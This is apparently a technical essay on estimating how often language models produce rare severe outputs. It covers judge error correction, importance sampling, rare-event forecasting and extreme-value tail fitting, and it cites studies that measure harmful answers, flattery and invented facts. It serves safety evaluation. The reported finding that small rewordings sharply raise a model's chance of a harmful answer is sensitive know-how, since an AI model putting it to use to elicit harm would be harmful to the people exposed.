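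Among more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion or loss of autonomy rose, especially from about June 2025. But people who rate conversations are a different population from all users, and more vulnerable people may have started rating them. The trend therefore doesn't show that prevalence rose among users in general.

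### Reweighting a test to match real use

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use can correct for an unrepresentative mix:

estimated prevalence = sum over groups g of w_g × r_g

Here w_g is the group's share of real use and r_g is its tail rate in the test.

The Claude study shows how much this can matter. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was about 5% for health and wellness and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of prompts about relationships, health and software, with rates of 8%, 5% and 0.5%. Its overall rate is 4.5%. If real use is 5% relationships, 5% health and 90% software and similar tasks, the reweighted rate is

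0.05 × 8% + 0.05 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.1%

The calculation is accurate only to the extent that the test prompts in each group resemble the prompts real users send. If the test's relationship prompts all come from people in abusive marriages, weighting them by the share of all relationship questions will exaggerate the rate. The groups also have to cover everything people do with the product, and the test has to use the same settings as the product.

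Reweighting has a more basic limit when outputs are rare. Suppose prompts from people in crisis make up 0.1% of real use and 20% of the replies to them are severe. They contribute 0.02% to the prevalence. The evaluator also tries 3,000 different ordinary prompts, with one output for each, and finds nothing severe. It is tempting to enter zero for these, but if their true rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^3,000, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.1%. In general, when *n* independent observations contain no severe output, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about

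3 / n

By the "rule of three", the ordinary prompts could contribute up to 0.1%, five times as much as the crisis prompts, so the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. Testing more crisis prompts won't narrow this range much. To show that ordinary prompts contribute less than a tenth as much as crisis prompts, the evaluator would need to test about 150,000 ordinary prompts and find no severe outputs, unless a method such as importance sampling reduces the number needed.

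Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three on real data. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found none in which a user at risk received no crisis resources, so the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. Only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm, however. With no failures in six cases, the failure rate among such conversations could be as high as 39%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, and this figure comes from solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05.)

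OpenAI has tried to avoid reweighting by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the opening of each and had the new model write the next reply. The prompts therefore occur in roughly their natural proportions, and the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

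This is probably the best approach for a company that has the data, though the conversations come only from users who allow OpenAI to use them. They also reflect how people talked to the old model. If the new model is warmer and people start confiding in it, the old conversations will contain too few of the prompts that matter. A severe output that occurs once in 100,000 replies will still be missing from most samples of a few thousand.

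### Forty answers to one prompt

The rule of three assumes independent observations. Repeated samples of one prompt are independent once that prompt is fixed, so the 63% calculation is valid. But they aren't independent observations of prompts in general, because they all share whatever makes that prompt safe or dangerous. The fortieth sample therefore adds little information about how the model would answer a different prompt.

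Suppose 1 prompt in 100 always produces a severe output and the others never do. An evaluator who tries 800 different prompts once each has a 0.03% chance of finding no severe outputs. One who tries 20 different prompts 40 times each also gets 800 outputs, but has an 82% chance of finding no severe ones.

The WildChat part of the Gemma study had this design, with 40 samples for each of 20 questions. No model scored 5 or above at the first turn. If the 800 samples were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.4%. If the prompt determines the outcome, there are only 20 independent observations, and up to 14% of ordinary questions could produce high frustration without any rejection. The second assumption is extreme, and presenting 14% as likely would be misleading, but an upper limit of 0.4% is too low.

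A standard formula covers the cases in between. With *m* samples per prompt, the effective number of independent observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between outputs for the same prompt. In the WildChat design, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 800 samples to about 163, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 39. There is some sign that individual questions mattered. For three of the nine models, the most frustrated reply was to the same question, about a "De Monsa rule" that may not exist.

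To estimate prevalence on a fixed budget, an evaluator should therefore use as many different prompts as possible, and sample a prompt repeatedly only to learn how that prompt behaves. The evaluator can compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts instead of single outputs, as Hu and colleagues did when they gave the same 600 prompts to six models. Replies within a conversation, and conversations with the same user, should likewise be kept together when resampling.

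### When most of the flags are wrong

A judge's errors can distort a low rate much more than a high one. The judge's sensitivity is the share of severe outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-severe outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are severe, a true rate of 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90 of the severe outputs and 999 of the other 99,900. The measured rate is 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged outputs are severe.

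In the Ash study, the judge flagged all six of the conversations about suicide or self-harm in the random sample of 600. It also flagged five others, a specificity of 99.2%, so the reported rate was 1.8% when the true rate was 1.0%. In the Claude study, if Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate of 0.076%.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade prompts and responses in each of the four categories of harm. Its specificity was similar for prompts (about 96%) and responses (about 95%), but 82% of its flags on prompts were correct, compared with 23% on responses. One reason is that harm was rarer in the responses, at about 3% of labels compared with 17% for prompts. GPT-5 missed 76 of the 146 harmful labels for responses, but it also raised 233 false alarms, so it flagged twice as much harm as there was.

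Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it comes from solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

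The main difficulty is uncertainty about the specificity. If the evaluator estimates it at 98.8% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is −0.1%, and if the estimate is 99.2%, the corrected rate is 0.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend products or films missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studied whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets negative results to zero. Its judge had a specificity of 96.8%, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. That was acceptable for similar comments, but the method would be useless for measuring rare severe outputs.

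*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which makes the denominator small. If the judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found roughly a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents and raised no flags on one set of conversations.

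The evaluator must also assume that the judge errs equally often on the labelled texts and on the texts being counted. This is doubtful when the labels come from a difficult test and the count comes from ordinary use. A difficult test contains many borderline replies, which are easy to flag by mistake, while most everyday replies are far from the threshold. Specificity measured on the test would then be too low for everyday use, and the correction would subtract too much.

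When severe outputs are rare, human labels may be more useful for counting them than for correcting the judge. To estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points, people have to label about 9,500 non-severe outputs, and the corrected rate in the example would still be uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. If they instead labelled 9,500 random outputs and counted the severe ones, the uncertainty would be about 0.06 points.

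*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human count and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. But even unlimited ratings from the judge in the example could reduce the variance of the human count by only about 7%, because so few of the judge's flags are right.

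A better way to use such a judge is to have people read everything it flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs and confirm 90 as severe, which removes the false alarms even if the judge's specificity is unknown. They should also read a random sample of unflagged outputs to look for severe ones the judge missed. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs could be severe, so the true rate is between roughly 0.09% and 0.19%. This range is still wide, but it is much closer to the truth than 1.1%.

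### Noise in the scores

Severity scores fitted to comparisons have the same problem even when the judge is right on average. Suppose the true scores of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. The true tail rate is 0.14%. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

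√(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12

The threshold is then only 2.68 standard deviations above the mean, and the measured tail rate is about 0.37%. An error of this size is realistic, since the standard error was 0.47 in the earlier example of a reply compared ten times with each of three anchors.

Noise pushes scores down as often as up, but many more outputs lie just below a high threshold than above it, so more cross it upwards than downwards. In this example, only about a quarter of the outputs that score above 3 have a true score above 3. The effect is much smaller for a low threshold. With a threshold of 1, the noise would raise the rate only from 16% to 19%.

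A common remedy for noisy scores is to shrink them towards the average. Here the best estimate of an output's true score is 0.8 times its measured score, since the true scores account for 1/1.25 of the variance. Shrinking is sensible for estimating a single output's severity, but counting the shrunken scores above 3 gives a tail rate of 0.04%, which is far too low because the shrunken scores are less spread out than the true ones.

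An evaluator can instead subtract the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores and calculate the tail rate from the remaining variance. This gives the right answer in the example because the true scores are known to be normal. But real scores may have a longer tail, and the noise may be larger for the worst texts, which are the hardest to place. It is safer to collect more comparisons for every output above the threshold or somewhat below it. Rechecking only the outputs above the threshold can lower the count but not raise it, because severe outputs that noise pushed below the threshold stay uncounted.

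## Estimating rare and extreme outputs

When severe outputs are too rare to appear in an ordinary test, an evaluator can use more efficient sampling to estimate how often outputs cross a known threshold. Estimating how bad outputs could get beyond anything the test produced requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which is much harder to defend, especially on a scale built from comparisons.

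### Importance sampling

If a fraction *p* of outputs are severe, an estimate of *p* from *n* outputs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). For example, measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million samples (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *SCARCE*, 2026).

Importance sampling can manage with far fewer. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the target model that writes severe text more often, then weights each output to undo the effect of the alteration:

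estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over the k samples x of h(x) × P_target(x) / P_altered(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the output x is severe and 0 otherwise, and each P is the probability that the model in question would write exactly x. The evaluator computes each P by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two possible replies to a prompt are severe.

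| Severe reply | Chance from the target model | Chance from the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Y | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

The true rate of severe replies is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who takes 500 samples from the target model has a 95% chance of seeing none. In 500 samples from the altered model, X and Y will each appear about 50 times, so the estimate is (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002) / 500 = 0.0001. Its typical error is about 11%, and plain sampling would need more than 850,000 outputs to match that accuracy.

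The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely writes a kind of severe reply that the target model does write. For example, an alteration that makes a model crueller might not make it more likely to give frightening medical detail. If a third severe reply, Z, has a chance of 0.0003 from the target model and 0.0001 from the altered one, the true rate rises to 0.0004. In 95% of tests with 500 samples, Z never appears and the estimate stays near 0.0001, which is too low. In the other 5%, Z appears with a weight of 3 and pushes the estimate to 0.006 or more, so the estimates are still right on average.

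### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on five models with openly available weights (the numbers that define a model). They took the 313 harmful requests from Souly and colleagues' benchmark, without any jailbreaks, and had a judge score how useful each answer would be to a wrongdoer. Scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or above counted as harmful.

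They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request so they could compare the estimates with them. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

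The 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of requests, and for many of those requests only a handful of the 10,000 answers were harmful. Some of it may also come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, but the figures don't show how much of the increase comes from false alarms.

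The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with those from the 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of around 1 in 10,000, for instance, took about 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent but leading questions, and it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rarest. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the smallest estimates are.

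Small changes in wording had very large effects. Another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Ten thousand samples are enough to confirm a figure like 28% but far too few for 1 in 8 million. Plain sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. This sensitivity to wording is another reason to spread samples over many prompts.

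The method requires the model's weights to make the altered version, so evaluators outside the company can't use it on most of the strongest commercial models. It also reduces the judge's scores to a yes or no, so an answer that barely passes 0.75 counts the same as the worst possible answer. An evaluator with a severity scale could set h(x) to 1 for outputs at or above an anchor and reuse the same samples for several anchors.

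False alarms would remain a problem, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's outputs, including those it flags by mistake. In the example with X and Y, the altered model writes a mild reply 80% of the time and the target model almost always does, so mild replies have an average weight of about 1.25. One mild reply wrongly scored as severe would add about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

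### Methods that don't need the weights

An evaluator without the weights can split one rare event into several commoner ones. For the four anchors that scored 0, 2, 3 and 5, the calculation is

P(S ≥ 5) = P(S ≥ 2) × P(S ≥ 3 | S ≥ 2) × P(S ≥ 5 | S ≥ 3)

where S is an output's severity score. If each factor is 10%, the rate at the top anchor is 0.1%. To estimate the second factor, the evaluator starts from the outputs that reached 2, makes variations that also reach 2, and counts how many reach 3. With 1,000 independent outputs at each stage, the typical error of the final rate is about 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 plain samples. The real error will be larger than 16% because variations on the same text resemble each other.

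According to Wang and colleagues, this method takes roughly 100,000 samples instead of 10 million to estimate the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar series of rising thresholds to estimate how often prompts make models consume excessive computing resources. It covers 10 open-weight models and two frontier models, so although one technique needs a model's weights, rare-event estimation in general does not.

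Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability formula, which gives a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Their procedure cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores. A correction like the weights in importance sampling then recovers the original frequencies. With the same number of generated tokens as plain sampling, about 400 million, the procedure reached parts of the distribution that were orders of magnitude rarer. In the far tail, some estimates still changed by about 100% when the team doubled the run length, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten.

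This procedure needs only the model's outputs, but the evaluator must be able to make the model continue a partial text, which not every company allows. The evaluator must also score every new version, which for a scale built from comparisons means thousands or millions of comparisons with the anchors.

The stories with the highest reading ages were mostly gibberish. One featured a character called "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula treats as a very long word. A search for the highest severity scores could similarly turn up texts that the judge rates as severe but that wouldn't upset anyone, so people need to read a sample of the results.

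### Forecasts for a larger number of requests

Even a well-designed test covers far fewer requests than a popular product receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. It measures the chance of a harmful output for each request in a small test, then extrapolates from the ten highest chances to the scale of the deployment.

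The trend is a straight line after two logarithms. If *p* is a request's chance of producing the harmful output, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The power of ten has gone from −4 to −3, a reduction of a quarter, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by another quarter. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 50.

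The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used the results of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some were far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

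Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to each request would have taken too much computation. Importance sampling could provide better estimates for the same forecasts. In a smaller experiment that used sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

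The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which fails if users learn which requests get the replies they want or start using the model for something new. They also keep the definition of a harmful output fixed. If that definition is a severity of at least 3, an evaluator could forecast how often replies will reach 3 among a million requests, but the forecast would give no information about whether any reply will reach 6.

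### Extrapolating to worse outputs

Engineers who need to know how high a sea wall should be often have to predict floods worse than any on record. A standard approach, called peaks over threshold, takes all the observations above a high threshold *u* and fits a curve to how far they exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

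P(S − u > y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail, in which each equal step up the scale cuts the remaining share by the same factor. The tail thins out more slowly than this if ξ is positive (a heavy tail), and stops at a maximum of σ/|ξ| above the threshold if ξ is negative.

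Suppose 5% of a model's outputs score above 2, none has reached 5, and σ is 0.5. The forecast for outputs above 5 depends almost entirely on ξ.

| Shape ξ | Forecast share of outputs above 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| −0.1 | about 1 in 190,000 |
| −0.2 | none, because the maximum is 4.5 |

Estimating ξ well enough to choose between these rows takes a lot of data. The standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of outputs above the threshold. With 2,000 outputs, 100 of them above a threshold of 2, the standard error is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0 would have a 95% interval covering every row of the table.

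*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a small sample can be misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, perturbing a model's input appeared to raise the ξ of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models requires at least 1,570 outputs above the threshold from each, or about 31,000 prompts per model if 5% of outputs exceed it.

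### A slope for factual errors

Earthquakes follow a simple rule, in which each step up in magnitude makes them rarer by a roughly constant factor. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, applied the same rule to the severity of factual errors:

log10 N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

*N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects the total number of errors, and *b* is the slope. Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer when *b* is 1 but only about three times rarer when *b* is 0.5, so a smaller *b* means a heavier tail. The rule is the generalised Pareto formula with ξ fixed at 0 and σ equal to 0.434/*b*.

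The study put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Language-model judges gave each answer an absolute rating from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Wang then looked for pairs of models with error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but slopes whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. Of the 210 possible pairs, 85 met these criteria with scores based on human ratings, and 31 did with the judges' scores alone.

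In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. The published counts show practically the same rate for both models at a severity of 3 or more, about 4,260 errors per million questions, and a higher rate for Ministral at 2.5 or more. These counts don't support the much heavier tail for DeepSeek that the slopes suggest (0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral).

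The slopes differ so much because they describe different parts of the distribution. A program chose where each model's fit should start, at a severity of 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. If both fits start at 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.53, which is lower than DeepSeek's. If both start at 2.5, DeepSeek's slope is about 0.93, calculated from the published counts. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since only 44 of DeepSeek's errors and 73 of Ministral's were that severe.

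Other results also depended on how many extreme errors there were to fit. When Wang started every model's fit at 2.5, 27 pairs of models still differed, but only 2 did when the fits started at 3.0. Requiring at least 200 errors in the fitted part of the tail, instead of 30, reduced the number of differing pairs from 30 to 10, partly because only 9 models met the stricter requirement, which left just 36 pairs to compare.

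The study also tested extrapolation by using the slope for easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Predictions for only 4 of the 21 models came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. Hard questions made errors more common at every level of severity, and this increase can't be predicted from a slope. To its credit, the paper reports this failure and several others against criteria fixed in advance. *ERRORQUAKE* gives good reason to report the severity of errors as well as their number, but the share of errors at each level is a more reliable measure of severity than the slope.

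### The average of the worst 5%

A tail rate ignores how far outputs exceed the threshold. If the five worst of a model's 100 outputs all score 3, and another model's five worst score 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, both models have a tail rate of 5% at a threshold of 3. The average of the worst 5% would separate them, at 3 and 4. In symbols, it is

average of the worst 5% = E[S | S ≥ s_95]

where s_95 is the 95th percentile of the scores. Financial analysts call it conditional value at risk and use it to describe the losses on a portfolio's worst days.

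Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used it to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, so each model's figure rests on about 45 answers. Three language models judged every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The study combined these into a harm score H between 0 and 1, then converted it to

L = −ln(1 − H)

which spreads out the top of the scale. An H of 0.95 becomes 3.0, and an H of 0.999 becomes 6.9.

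Models sometimes ranked differently by their worst 5% than by their overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average L than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher average over its worst 5% (3.78 against 3.50). The largest differences ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The study reports the average of the worst 5% of answers in both units, H and L, and the two units rank two models differently. Qwen3-235B is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in L (3.895 against 3.868), while Gemini is worse in H (0.971 against 0.967). The models are too close for the ranking to matter much, but sampling error can't explain the reversal, because both figures come from the same answers and judgments. Abhishek and colleagues describe H and L as meaningful only for ordering answers, whereas an average also depends on the distances between scores.

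### How the unit changes the tail

For a scale built from comparisons, this dependence on the unit is the main objection to any claim about the shape of the tail. Suppose severity scores in log-odds have an exponential tail, so that for high scores

P(S > s) = C × exp(−s/σ)

where C is a constant. The same model can express severity as odds, by replacing each score S with exp(S), the "strength" in Zermelo's procedure. An output's odds exceed *x* exactly when its score exceeds ln *x*, so

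P(exp(S) > x) = C × exp(−ln(x)/σ) = C × x^(−1/σ)

This is a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail. The evaluator could also express severity as the probability that an output is judged more severe than an anchor with a score of 0. That probability can't exceed 100%, so the tail has a maximum. When σ is 0.5 and 5% of outputs score above 2, the three versions compare as follows.

| Unit | The same threshold in each unit | Share of outputs above it | Shape ξ |
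|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Odds | 20 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Chance of beating the anchor | 95% | 0.7% | −0.5 |

All three versions predict the same choices, so the judge's choices can't show which unit is right. An evaluator could truthfully report an exponential tail, a heavy tail or a tail with a maximum. The share above the threshold is 0.7% in every case.

A gap in the log-odds that the Bradley–Terry model produces measures how reliably the judge tells two texts apart, which may not match how much they differ in severity. A judge could be as sure that one rude reply is worse than another as that a cruel reply is worse than a rude one. Thurstone's model would place the most severe texts closer together than Bradley–Terry does, which makes the tail thinner. The size of ξ for the odds also depends on the judge. If a less consistent judge shrinks every gap to 0.6 times its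 size, σ and ξ both fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

Tail averages have the same weakness. Suppose model A's five worst outputs all score 3, while model B's score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5. A has the higher average in log-odds (3.0 against 2.6), but B has the higher average in odds (36 against 20). If σ were 1 or more, the odds would have no finite average, and the average odds of the worst 5% would never settle, however many outputs an evaluator collected.

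The effect is large in real data. Zhou scored completions from four models with Detoxify, a classifier that returns a probability that a text is toxic. For the top 1% of Mistral Nemo's scores, ξ was −1.01 in probabilities and −0.18 in log-odds. For the top 5%, ξ in probabilities was 1.21, which would normally suggest an extremely heavy tail. Zhou treats the light tail in log-odds as the true one, and the formula fit much better in that unit. That fit is a reason to calculate in log-odds, but it doesn't make log-odds a measure of harm.

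A fixed anchor doesn't protect a forecast from this problem if the evaluator has to extrapolate to reach it. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, estimated the height that North Sea waves should exceed once in 100 years. Analysing the heights gave a ξ of −0.12 and an estimate of 14.7 metres. Analysing the squares of the heights, which are proportional to the force on an oil platform, gave a ξ of 0.11 and an estimate, converted back to height, of 16.3 metres. They proposed estimating the best power of the measurements from the data and including the uncertainty about that power in the forecast. A simpler precaution is to extrapolate in both log-odds and odds, since the data don't justify either forecast if the two differ widely.

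### What outside calibration could restore

A tail average becomes meaningful if the evaluator can convert scores into a quantity with its own unit, such as minutes of distress. Suppose model A's five worst replies all score 3, while model B's score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If a study found that replies with scores of 2, 3 and 5 upset people for an average of 2, 10 and 60 minutes, A's replies would average 10 minutes of distress and B's 13.6, making B's worse. If a reply at 5 upset people for only 20 minutes, B's average would fall to 5.6 and A's would be worse. Measuring how long readers stay upset could show which case is right, but the comparisons alone can't.

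Mapping scores to expert labels converts each score into the chance that an expert would call the text severe. The average of that chance over the worst 5% of outputs is easy to interpret, but it can't exceed 100%. Once nearly all experts call a text severe, a far worse text gets nearly the same value, so the mapping loses the differences among extreme outputs that a tail average is supposed to capture.

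Evaluators could also ask people for trade-offs, such as how many replies like the one at 3 would be as bad as one reply like the one at 5. An answer of 20 would give the reply at 5 twenty times the weight of the reply at 3. People's answers would probably vary widely. The average would express their values more than any measured effect, but readers of the report could see those values and disagree with them.

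Any such conversion is least certain for the worst texts, where the isotonic and logistic estimates in the earlier example were furthest apart. Evaluators can improve it by having people assess extreme texts from other sources, such as other models or human writers. These assessments would show how bad a text with a score of 7 is, but not how often the target model would produce one.

### Errors at the top of the scale

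All these methods also treat the scores as exact, although the highest scores are usually the least precise. Errors inflate the average of the worst 5% because outputs whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to be included. In the earlier example, true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The true average of the worst 5% is 2.06 above the mean, but the measured average is 2.31. The 5% of outputs with the highest measured scores have a true average of only 1.84.

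The fit of the curve may not reveal the problem. If the true scores have an exponential tail with σ equal to 0.5, errors of the same size raise the share of outputs above any high threshold by about 65% and leave the slope unchanged. Errors that grow towards the top of the scale can also make the tail look heavier.

An unbeaten text's score also rises with the number of comparisons, from 2.4 after 10 wins to 4.6 after 100 in the earlier example. If it is one of the five outputs in the worst 5%, the extra comparisons raise the average of those five by 0.44. An evaluator can still count the text towards a tail rate, because beating the highest anchor every time is strong evidence that it lies above that anchor, whatever its exact score.
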